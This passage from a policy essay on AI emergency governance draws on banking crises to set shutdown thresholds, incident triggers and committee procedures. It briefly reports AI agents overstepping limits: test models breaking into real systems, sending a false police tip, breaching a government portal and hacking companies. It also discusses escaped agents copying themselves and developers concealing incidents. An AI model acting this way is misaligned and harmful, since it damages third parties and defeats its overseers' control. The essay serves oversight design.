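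Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the step is worthwhile, C / (r × L). Estimating p is usually the difficult part, because people tend to overestimate the evidence a single alarm provides.

For example, suppose an alarm system checks for escaped AI agents, and 1% of its checks involve a real escape. It detects 90% of real escapes but also goes off in 5% of harmless cases. In 10,000 checks, it would catch 90 of the 100 escapes and go off in 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 585 alarms would be real, so the probability of an escape after one alarm is about 15%.

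Suppose also that an escape would cause a loss of 100 units and that acting would avert half of it. A step that itself causes a loss of 2 units is then worthwhile if the probability of an escape is above 4%, and a step that causes a loss of 20 units is worthwhile only if it is above 40%. One alarm therefore justifies the smaller step but not the larger one. A second alarm with the same accuracy raises the probability to about 77%, enough to justify both steps, but only if its errors are independent of the first alarm's. If both alarms read the same faulty log, the second adds little evidence.

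The same rule applies to convening officials. In the table, a meeting is assumed to cost 0.1 units and to avert 5% of the loss by letting officials act sooner.

| Step | Cost | Share of loss averted | Probability needed | Before any alarm (1%) | After one alarm (15%) | After two independent alarms (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene the committee | 0.1 | 5% | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pause one test | 2 | 50% | 4% | No | Yes | Yes |
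| Switch off a widely used model | 20 | 50% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

Waiting for the second alarm usually makes action less effective, because r tends to fall with time. Once an agent has copied itself widely, switching off the original might avert only a tenth of the loss. The cheap step would then be worthwhile only if the probability of an escape were at least 20%, and the costly one would not be worthwhile even if the escape were certain. If the committee expects r to fall that quickly, it may have to act on weaker evidence than it would like.

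It can also reduce the harm done by the emergency step itself. The Bank of England's daily limit and end date did this by capping how much public money was at risk. If officials limited the shutdown to 48 hours and so cut the harm it causes from 20 units to 6, the required probability would drop to 12%, and one alarm would be enough. This assumes that a short shutdown prevents as much harm as a long one, which it might if engineers can close the gap in that time.

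The rule is least helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, switching the model off becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.4%. That is below the base rate, so officials should switch it off without waiting for any alarm. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may accept that conclusion, while others will reject the estimate of L. The two sides should debate the estimate before an emergency, because a committee won't settle it in one night.

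### Finding triggers for AI

American banks calculate their capital ratios from common legal definitions and report them every quarter, and a low ratio is directly linked to failure. AI has no agreed equivalent for measuring how close a developer is to losing control of an agent, or how close a model is to making a serious attack possible. This matters less than it seems, because the capital ratio was itself a late sign of trouble. For now, a list of events is probably a better trigger for convening a committee than any index of risk.

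The most developed list comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". Three events lead to escalation at once, whether or not anyone has suffered harm:

- an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
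- a model's weights, the numbers someone needs to run a copy of it, leave the developer's control
- the developer loses control of a system

The precedent is in public health, where countries must report even one case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have met the third condition on the first day.

Most existing legal triggers require harm to have occurred. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act also requires harm for nearly all of its "serious incidents". Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may detect the theft of weights but can't see what the thief does with them, so nobody may ever be able to confirm that SB 53's condition is met. Triggers that require harm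 have the same weakness as the capital ratio, which also measures damage after it has happened.

Where damage is the right measure, the threshold still has to be set at the right level. SB 53 also uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These are easy to apply but much too high for convening a committee. DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, sets lower thresholds on several measures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two member states. It also requires firms to add together incidents that share a root cause. A rule like that would have been useful in 2026, when Anthropic's test models broke into real systems, sent a false police tip and submitted 20 visa applications. Some of these incidents look trivial alone, but together they suggest a problem with how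 the company ran its tests.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The sample is small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Their first criterion is whether AI was a cause, which makes sense for deciding who needs international help. It would be too strict as a convening trigger, for which plausible AI involvement should be enough.

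Severity scales have a similar weakness. Each company can write its own, so a committee can't compare a "level 3" at one with a "level 3" at another. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance, but they leave a common scoring system to future work.

A common scale for emergencies needs to score potential harm as well as harm already done. In one case that Gomez and colleagues tested, security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 out of 5, but misuse of the tokens could have raised it to 4 or 5. The score for potential harm should decide whether the committee meets, because an escaped agent that has not yet done anything would rank near the bottom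 on actual harm.

Capability jumps need their own triggers because there may be no incident to score. In their published safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. These capability thresholds are the closest thing AI has to a bank's capital ratio, but the company chooses the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result. A government shouldn't base a shutdown order on such a threshold alone, but it could reasonably require developers to call it whenever they find that a model has crossed one or can't rule that out.

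Benchmark surprises could be another convening trigger. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and a surprise is a gap between a model's score and what forecasters expected. If officials expected a new model to complete 30% of the tasks in a hacking test and it completes 70%, their plans for defending hospitals and power companies may already be out of date. Fixed thresholds also go out of date, as they did with circuit breakers. A 350-point drop was a smaller percentage fall in 1997 than it would have been in 1988, and AI scores change far faster than share prices did. Exchanges now recalculate their thresholds every day. Officials would need to update their forecasts at least with each new generation of models, and replace a test once models can complete nearly all of it.

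A benchmark would have caught the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December only if someone had thought to test for them. The list of triggers therefore needs an open-ended entry that requires a developer to call when it discovers a serious danger no other trigger covers.

### Gaming and false alarms

A company that knows the threshold can try to stay just below it. Between examinations, bank regulators rely largely on figures the banks report themselves, and AI developers have even more control over the evidence. A developer could describe an escape as a test that went slightly wrong, value the damage at just under the legal limit, or postpone an awkward evaluation until after a product launch. Gomez and colleagues note that developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

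A company has less reason to hide that it has crossed a threshold if the result is only a confidential call rather than an automatic shutdown. This is another reason to keep the triggers for convening the committee separate from its powers to act. Separating them won't stop a company from hiding a crossing if it fears what the committee may do next, so some triggers should depend on evidence from outside the developer, such as a victim's report or a cloud provider's records.

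Low thresholds create the opposite problem of too many alarms. Using the invented figures again, suppose ten developers each run the check once a week. That is 520 checks a year, with about 5 real escapes and 26 false alarms. A minister called out for nothing every second week will soon send a deputy or stop answering. Each false alarm therefore reduces the attention that the next real one will get.

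Raising the threshold would lead to fewer calls, but it would also miss more real escapes. A better approach is for a single alarm to be enough to call in a small group of duty officials, who have an hour or two to look for independent evidence and can take only minor, reversible steps. They call the ministers or agency heads if they find that evidence or can't rule out serious harm in that time. A few events, such as the theft of an advanced model's weights, should skip this stage because a false alarm is less likely and delay would do serious damage.

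Harms that are always present need a different kind of trigger. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be on, and officials would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggering on an abnormal change in the rate, much as banks monitor fraud losses against a normal level. This requires shared definitions and regular data, but so far companies have published only occasional figures.

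The same shortage of data affects every threshold proposed here. Nobody yet knows how often escapes happen or how often alarms are false, so the first thresholds will be guesses. Officials can improve them by recording every alarm, including those they dismiss, and what it turned out to be.

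## Deciding who sits, who leads and how decisions are taken

A duty official who confirms an alarm at midnight has to know whom to call, and those people have to know which of them decides. In 2007 Britain had a standing committee for failing banks, with fixed members and a written division of duties. The committee had known for a month that one bank was in trouble, but it still took almost four days to stop the run on that bank.

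### Northern Rock, August and September 2007

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that got only 22% of its funding from ordinary savers. It borrowed most of the rest in financial markets, where it had to keep renewing its loans, and those markets froze on 9 August 2007. Three authorities shared responsibility for responding. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England looked after the stability of the whole system and could lend, and the Treasury controlled public money. The Treasury had to authorise any rescue (National Audit Office, 2009), but nobody was clearly in charge of preparing one.

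Milne and Wood (2008), in *Shattered on the Rock*, reconstructed the sequence of events from evidence given to Parliament. Northern Rock warned the FSA on 13 August. Deputies from the three authorities discussed the bank the next day, and by 16 August its chairman had talked to the Governor of the Bank of England, Mervyn King, about a possible rescue loan. The principals, the ministers or agency heads who can commit their institutions, first met about the bank on 3 September, 20 days after their deputies had discussed it.

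Meanwhile, a large high-street bank had shown interest in buying Northern Rock if it could borrow as much as £30 billion. King had taken no part in the FSA's talks with this buyer, and said the request reached him through "one pretty vague telephone call". He advised against the loan, and the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, agreed.

By 10 September an emergency loan to Northern Rock itself was the only option left. The authorities planned to announce it on Monday 17 September, but rumours started on the Thursday before, so the deputies moved the announcement to 7 a.m. on Friday. The BBC broke the story at 8.30 p.m. on Thursday, before the terms were final. Queues formed outside the branches, and customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full, so joining the queue was sensible. Darling announced a full government guarantee after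 5 p.m. on Monday, more than 92 hours after the BBC's report, and the run stopped.

Officials later disagreed about whether anyone had considered a guarantee earlier. A deputy governor, Sir John Gieve, implied that the authorities had thought about it and chosen to take the risk. Hector Sants of the FSA had only "some vague recollection" of a working group mentioning it. King and Darling said they first discussed it on the Sunday, the third day of the run.

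The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published in January 2008 after Parliament's inquiry, blamed the deputies for failing to plan the guarantee. It found that the authorities should have finalised and announced the loan within hours of deciding on it, and that the three-way system lacked "a clear leadership structure". The committee wanted to keep that system but give one authority the powers to deal with failing banks. It ruled out the FSA for this role to keep some "creative tension" between regulators. A practical reason for this separation is that a supervisor that has approved a bank's plans for years may be slow to declare that the bank has failed.

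Poor leadership was one cause, but Britain also had no law for taking over a failing bank quickly, so even a decisive leader would have had few tools. King argued that announcing a guarantee together with the loan would have been irresponsible, because people would have asked why it was necessary. Mayes and Wood concluded in *Lessons from the Northern Rock* that the failure lay in practical implementation, and that relationships between the authorities were crucial.

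The FSA's own audit found that key meetings about the bank went unrecorded and that senior managers were not engaged enough. But the audit covered only the period up to 9 August 2007, according to a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The emergency began that day, so the audit is less useful for judging how the FSA responded to it.

A clear leader in August would not have needed much foresight to ask what the authorities would do if savers panicked, and then have lawyers draft the guarantee. The authorities had four weeks to do this, but they spent so long on the wording during the final weekend that they missed Monday's market opening.

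### Putting one body in charge

The government first tried to fix the arrangement in 2009 by turning the three-way committee into a Council for Financial Stability. The Treasury Committee called this largely cosmetic. According to MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*, the MPs complained that nobody had been formally responsible for financial stability before, and that now five bodies were. King told them that two weeks before the Treasury published its plan, he had "no idea" what would be in it.

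The Financial Services Act 2012 abolished the FSA. The Bank of England now runs the response to a failing bank, using resolution powers that date from 2009. It must tell the Treasury as soon as public money may be at risk, and only the Chancellor can commit that money. In a serious crisis the Chancellor can also give the Bank orders.

The new system was tested in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary got into trouble along with its parent. On Friday evening the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. Early on Monday it sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, without using public money. This was a much easier case than Northern Rock, since the subsidiary had only about £7 billion in deposits and a strong buyer wanted it. But in 2007 King had said that British takeover rules made a weekend sale of a listed bank impossible. By 2023 the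 law allowed such a sale, and an institution was responsible for carrying it out.

### Two procedures built for speed

Having one body lead works when that body already has the power to act. But some decisions have such serious consequences that lawmakers want several institutions to agree, and designers must then find a way for them to do so in one night.

The US systemic risk exception lets regulators protect all of a failed bank's depositors when the usual method, which is the cheapest for the insurance fund, would endanger the financial system. The law sets out these steps:

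1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend the exception in writing.
2. At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board do the same.
3. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and decides.
4. The Secretary documents the decision and notifies Congress within three days, and the Government Accountability Office later reviews it.

On Sunday 12 March 2023 the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards voted unanimously for the exception for SVB and Signature Bank, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it that evening. The vote required only four of the FDIC's five directors and four of the six Federal Reserve governors then in office, so two dissenting FDIC directors could have stopped it. The procedure was quick because the staff had prepared the case on Saturday and the law specified which votes were necessary.

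Requiring several approvals can let each institution rely on the others' judgment, even though the requirement is meant to make each one think for itself. In September 2008 regulators used the exception to support a sale of Wachovia, then one of the largest US banks. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, told her board that she was not completely comfortable with the decision. She went along with it partly because the law gave several decision-makers a say.

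The European Union's procedure for large banks in the euro area has a clock:

1. The European Central Bank declares that a bank is failing or likely to fail.
2. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, checks that no private solution would arrive in time and that resolution is in the public interest. It then adopts a plan.
3. The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse the plan or object. During the first 12 it can ask the Council, where national governments sit, to object on public-interest grounds.
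4. If either body's objection calls for changes, the Board has eight hours to make them.
5. The national authority carries out the plan.

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that was running out of cash, went through all this overnight. The European Central Bank made its declaration on Tuesday 6 June 2017. Spain's resolution authority collected bids during the night, and Banco Santander offered €1. The Board adopted the plan early on Wednesday, the Commission endorsed it before markets opened, and the branches opened as usual under a new owner. Shareholders and holders of some of the bank's debt lost their entire investment.

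Preparation probably mattered more that night than the deadlines did. The Board had hired a firm in May to value the bank, and the estimates ranged from €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. Officials acted on that range because the bank would have run out of money before they had a better figure. They also acted midweek, which makes Banco Popular a better model for AI incidents than most bank rescues.

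The Single Resolution Board's way of handling disagreement is also worth copying. A small group of the Board's full-time members and the national authorities concerned prepares a plan and tries to reach consensus by a deadline its chair sets. If the group misses the deadline, the full-time members decide by simple majority, so a national authority can argue for its own banks but can't stall the decision.

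A later court case showed a drawback of dividing the work this way. Investors sued over the plan, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they had to challenge the Commission's endorsement, because the endorsement made the plan binding. The Commission was therefore legally answerable for a decision it had spent only a few hours on, after the Board had spent weeks preparing it. Whoever gives an order its final approval should expect to be legally answerable for it too, and should receive the file early.

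### Councils that talk and bodies that act

Governments often respond to a crisis by creating a council of agency heads. These councils differ greatly in which actions they can order, even though they look alike on paper.

| Body | Legal basis | Chair | Members | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Working Group on Financial Markets | Executive order, 1988 | Treasury Secretary | 4 | Nothing |
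| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Act of Congress, 2010 | Treasury Secretary | 10 with votes, 5 without | Can place a large non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision |
| Financial Policy Committee | Act of Parliament, 2012 | Governor of the Bank of England | 12 with votes, 1 from the Treasury without | Can direct two regulators to use certain tools, such as extra capital requirements |

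President Reagan set up the President's Working Group by executive order after the 1987 stock market crash. An executive order can't give a group powers that Congress has not granted, but each of this group's four members runs an institution with its own powers. The group is small enough to confer in one phone call, and once the four agree, they can use those powers to act.

Even a council without powers can affect events when people hear that it is meeting. On Sunday 23 December 2018, with share prices already falling, US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin announced that he would convene the President's Working Group on Financial Markets the next day. Many investors wondered what he knew that they didn't, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7% in Monday's shortened session. Other news also worried investors that day, so the announcement was at most part of the cause. An AI committee should be able to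 meet without announcing it.

Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council a firmer basis and a few real powers after the 2008 crisis. Two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, must agree to place a firm under Federal Reserve supervision, so the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council, has a veto. The council made its first such decisions in July 2013, three years after Congress created it. It can move faster in an emergency, but its main power changes who supervises a firm in the years ahead and doesn't help a firm that needs cash within days. When banks failed in March 2023, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury issued the decisive orders.

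The Financial Policy Committee lies in between. During the gilt crisis of September 2022 it recommended action, and the Bank of England then bought the gilts on its own authority, with a Treasury promise to cover any losses. The arrangement worked within a day because the people who gave the advice were largely those who could carry it out, as the Bank's Governor chairs the committee and several of his deputies sit on it.

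A statute therefore helps less than one might expect if it grants the wrong powers. A committee that has to act overnight benefits more from listing the orders it might need and checking that someone in the room has the authority to sign each one.

### Size, deputies and quorum

Large committees hold more expertise, but any member whose agreement is required may be unreachable when a decision is needed. Suppose officials have an 80% chance of reaching each member within an hour, independently of the others. If a decision needs all of three members, the chance of reaching them all in that time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If each member has an alternate who is equally easy to reach, the chance of filling each seat rises from 80% to 96%, because both people are out of reach only 4% of the time.

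| People needed for a decision | Without alternates | With one alternate each |
|---|---|---|
| All of 3 | 51% | 88% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | More than 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 99% |
| 7 of 10 | 88% | More than 99.9% |

The figures are invented, and real absences are not independent. A national holiday takes many people away at once, while a day's warning brings nearly everyone back, as it did in March 2023. The figures also leave out the time ten people need for discussion. Still, alternates improve the result in every row, and requiring unanimity makes a decision much less likely even in a group of three.

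Deputies are useful only if they have the authority to act. In the Northern Rock crisis, deputies met on the second day, but their early start was wasted because they neither planned a guarantee nor got their principals together for almost three weeks. An AI committee could require deputies to draft an order within a fixed number of hours, then call in the principals whether or not the deputies agree. If a principal can't be reached, the deputy should be able to sign the order. Each principal would have to grant that authority in writing beforehand, and in some cases the law would have to allow it.

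Choosing between a political and an independent leader is harder. Independent officials can act without worrying about the next election, and they usually know more. But they have weaker grounds for spending public money or cutting off a service that millions of people use. In finance, governments have mostly handled this by splitting the work. The American boards judge the danger to the banking system before the Treasury Secretary decides, and in Britain the Bank of England handles the failing bank while the Chancellor controls the money. In both countries the independent body puts its view on record before a politician takes the most expensive step.

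This answer fits AI reasonably well. Elected officials have no special authority on technical questions, such as whether an agent has escaped or can copy itself. But an elected government should answer for the decision whether to switch off a model that hospitals and payroll departments use, because that is a decision about who should bear the harm. In practice the division will blur, since technical evidence is rarely clear during an emergency and the experts' choice of words will influence the decision.

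### The American AI bodies

The Super Intelligence Force has more in common with the President's Working Group than with the FDIC. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that President Trump did not say at its launch what powers it would have. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary who is one of its vice chairs.

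The force has a named chair, which puts it ahead of Britain's arrangement in 2007. Its weakness is that none of its four leaders runs the Commerce Department, which issued the fastest government order in an AI case so far, the one that led Anthropic to shut off two models in June. In a similar case, Clayton would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary to sign. That may take five minutes if the two agree, but if they don't, it is unclear who below the President could settle the dispute.

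So far the force has mainly reviewed policy. At the October meeting where it adopted its charter, it commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk, which Gold listed as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Stan reported that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took on a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives had signed in September. Michael took on the system for reporting incidents. In early November the White House was still pointing to the commissioned report when journalists asked about AI safety.

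Trump also said that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press. Wide consultation is a good way to write policy, but it is too slow for an emergency. The force could handle both policy and emergencies if it chose a smaller group for emergencies and settled in writing who can convene it, who signs which order and who takes over when Clayton is away. The President can do all of that without Congress. It would be sensible to finish before the force's 120-day period ends in February, because an incident may happen before the rest of the policy is ready.

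The government's main technical testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research. These details come from an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

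The same investigation, relying on two anonymous former officials, found that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials were due to move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

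Critics fear that the White House could change or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the President could give the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. In an emergency, a direct line to the White House would save time, and a $10 million centre without a permanent head may otherwise struggle to get attention. But if the people who judge the danger report to the people who will have to answer for a shutdown, they may start to favour whatever judgement is easiest to defend. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since the centre no longer publishes.

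The systemic risk exception suggests a remedy that would keep the direct line. The centre's head could sign a short written finding and send it to every member of the emergency committee at the same time, and to Congress within a few days. The chair could overrule the finding but not edit it. This would protect the centre less than a board with fixed terms would, because a president can still dismiss the head, as the events of April showed, but it would leave a record of what the experts advised.

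Congress may create a stronger body. Three proposals were under consideration in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. This would put the power to act and the technical staff in the same institution, as the Bank of England's resolution role does.

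Housing the regulator in Commerce has drawbacks too. The department also exists to help American business grow, so its secretary would face pressure from both sides when a leading company's model had to go offline. A regulator that tests models before release could also end up in the same position as the FSA. In June the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release only days before it intervened. A separate emergency official or unit that had played no part in the approval would have less reason to defend it.

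### Britain and the European Union

Lord Vallance heads Britain's AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the Prime Minister and leads the government's wider work on AI. Planning for incidents with AI agents is separate. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was developing its plans with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. He wanted the government to be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

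Three bodies with overlapping duties will remind some readers of 2007, though the comparison is a little unfair because these plans are still in progress and Britain already has a general system for emergencies. One department normally takes the lead for each type of risk, and ministers meet in the Cabinet Office's briefing rooms, known as COBR, when the danger is serious enough. But an escaped agent doesn't fit one type. It could look like a cyberattack in the first hour and a failure of hospital services by the third. If the lead department changes with the diagnosis, the response will lose its leader just as the facts become clearer. It would be better to choose the lead department on the first night and keep it for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, whatever the cause turns out to be.

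The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and is testing the latest models, so it could supply the independent finding. But it depends on developers for access to models before release, and Narayan described recent talks with the companies and the US government to retain that access. The institute might therefore hesitate to accuse a company on thin evidence, so it seems wiser to require it to report what it finds and let someone else decide what to do about the company.

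In the European Union, the Commission already has the lead. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the daily work. A board with a representative from each member state gives advice, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. But the Act has no equivalent of the 24-hour deadline for banks. The Commission could set itself one, name a commissioner who can sign on behalf of the rest, and give member states, say, six hours to comment on a draft order.

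### Matching the number of signatures to the step

The more disruptive a committee's action, the more people should have to agree to it. One duty official should be able to convene the committee. The chair and the head of the technical agency might together order a pause of a single test. Switching off a widely used model would require a written technical finding, the votes of three out of five members and the signature of a minister or agency head with the legal power to order it.

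Those five could be the political chair, the technical agency's head, the official responsible for cyber defence, the official whose department holds the main legal powers, and a representative of the hospitals, banks and other services that a shutdown would harm. The last seat is easy to forget. When SVB failed, the damage to payrolls appeared within a day, and a committee made up only of AI and security experts might not foresee similar damage. Intelligence officials, diplomats and outside scientists can advise without a vote.

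The chair should set a time for the decision at the start of the meeting. If the members have not agreed by then, a majority decides, and dissenters can record their reasons. The body should also settle in advance what happens if a vote is tied or there is no quorum. For a brief and reversible step, such as a 12-hour pause, the chair could reasonably act alone, with the other members confirming or cancelling the order when they can be reached. By default, the chair should not be able to order a long shutdown alone, because one person with poor information can do a great deal of harm.

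## Getting the facts to the committee in time

Even a committee that can meet within the hour has to base its decision on the facts its members have by then. When the insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008, no public authority had the figures that mattered, so extra reporting would have helped. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had been criticising it in writing for well over a year before it failed in 2023, and they mainly needed to act on what they already knew.

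### The figures nobody had at AIG

A subsidiary of the global insurer American International Group (AIG) sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG promised to cover a buyer's losses if a particular debt went bad. By the end of 2007 its swaps covered $533 billion of debt, including bundles of risky American mortgages. Many buyers could demand cash as security when those bundles lost value or when AIG's credit rating fell. AIG could therefore run out of cash long before most of the debts defaulted.

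No regulator oversaw all of AIG. State officials supervised its insurance businesses, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency for savings banks, oversaw the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. Congress had largely exempted swaps from regulation in 2000, so nobody collected figures on who owed what to whom. John Reich, who ran the thrift agency, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how large AIG's liability on the swaps was.

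Private firms knew more than officials did, but each knew only its own contracts with AIG. Goldman Sachs had been demanding cash from AIG since July 2007, and other buyers followed. The commission and the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to review the bank rescues, both say officials learned the scale of the problem in the final days. AIG warned the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on Friday 12 September 2008 that it was running short of cash, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion the following Tuesday.

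The facts about an AI incident are likely to be scattered among several parties. The developer has the agent's logs, the cloud provider can see its network traffic, and the victim knows what it damaged. A committee that hears only from the developer may get an honest but badly incomplete account.

### The findings nobody acted on at Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are written criticisms that a bank has to correct. Six of them came from a review in late 2021 of how the bank would find cash in an emergency. The bank later failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Its managers sometimes changed the assumptions behind their risk measures instead of reducing the risk, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

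The review blamed the slow response partly on a cultural change that led supervisors to collect more and more evidence before acting. Randal Quarles, who ran supervision at the Federal Reserve until 2021, rejected that explanation. Both sides had reputations to protect, and there is better evidence for the delay than for either account of its cause.

The 31 findings also look more damning now than they did then. Many concerned governance and paperwork, and a long list can hide the few items that might bring down a bank within days. An AI committee's staff would do better to keep a short ranking of each developer's open problems and note which could become an emergency overnight.

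California's AI law, SB 53, could also leave warnings unread. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the section sets no deadline. The office is allowed, but not required, to pass reports to the federal government. A developer could comply in full without its report reaching someone who can convene a committee. Each report needs a named reader who must either pass it on or record why they didn't.

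### What financial supervisors built

The largest American banks have resident examiners, government staff who work in the bank's offices all year. They can ask for documents or question a trader the same day, without waiting for the bank to contact them. They also learn what the bank's figures usually look like, which makes an odd one easier to spot.

Examiners stationed inside a company can still miss problems, so someone has to notice when an expected report doesn't arrive. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 resident examiners in 2012, when traders in London lost it more than $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that some regular reports on the trading unit stopped arriving in early 2012. The examiners did not follow this up until the press had written about the trades.

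Banks also file routine data returns in a fixed format. The largest banks file the Federal Reserve's main return on available cash every day, but banks in SVB's class file it only once a month. Monthly returns help to spot a trend, but the run on SVB began and ended between two of them. The right frequency depends on how fast the danger can develop.

AIG's case showed that reports from separate firms do not reveal the state of the whole financial system. In 2010 Congress therefore created the Office of Financial Research, which gathers data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council and can legally compel disclosure with subpoenas. After Lehman Brothers failed, other firms struggled to work out what its many subsidiaries owed them, so officials also promoted a standard 20-character code to identify every company that trades in financial markets.

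The research office took until 2024, fourteen years after its creation, to adopt a rule requiring regular data on one large part of the market for short-term loans between financial firms. A power to demand data helps only if officials know what to ask for, and an AI body shouldn't expect to work that out during an emergency.

Confidentiality makes all this easier for banks to accept. Examiners' findings are secret, and a bank may not publish even flattering ones. Since 2006, a bank has also been able to give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. The drawback is that outsiders can't press a supervisor to act on findings they can't see, such as the 31 that were kept from SVB's depositors.

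### Why companies delay

A bank that borrows from the central bank in an emergency may signal that nobody else will lend to it. This stigma can keep banks from seeking help they need. *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) compares what banks paid to borrow through two Federal Reserve programmes: the discount window, where a bank asks for money by itself, and a regular auction, where many banks bid at once and received the money a few days later. Banks paid about 0.44 percentage points more at the auction than at the discount window, and 1.26 points more after Lehman failed.

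The auction worked better because taking part revealed little about any one bank. AI reporting could work the same way. Every large developer could file a monthly report of how many agent runs it had checked and how many control incidents and near misses it had found. Because all of them would file, filing would not make any one company look careless. Unlike silence, a report of zero incidents would also be a formal statement that investigators could later test.

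AI companies have been slow to tell outsiders even after finding a problem. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

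Wanting to get the facts right is a respectable reason for delay, but there are less respectable ones. Let D be what disclosure costs a company now in lawsuits, lost customers and management time. Let S be the cost if the story comes out later, and q the probability that it does. A company that cares only about its own costs will report if

q × S > D

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company 10 (D), being caught concealing it costs 30 (S), and the chance of being caught is 20% (q). Silence then costs 6 on average, which is less than disclosure, so the company keeps quiet. It would disclose if D fell to 5, or if q rose to 40%, which would raise the average cost of silence to 12. Legal protection reduces D, fines increase S, and independent detection increases q. The figures are invented, and real companies also care about their reputation for honesty, but a government that changes only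 one of these factors will have to change it a lot.

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). The law counts a developer as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to have much effect on whether a developer complies.

### AI reporting duties in December 2026

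The table shows the main duties and the voluntary code that accompanies the European duty. The code's deadlines come from its July 2025 text.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases a suitable authority, such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
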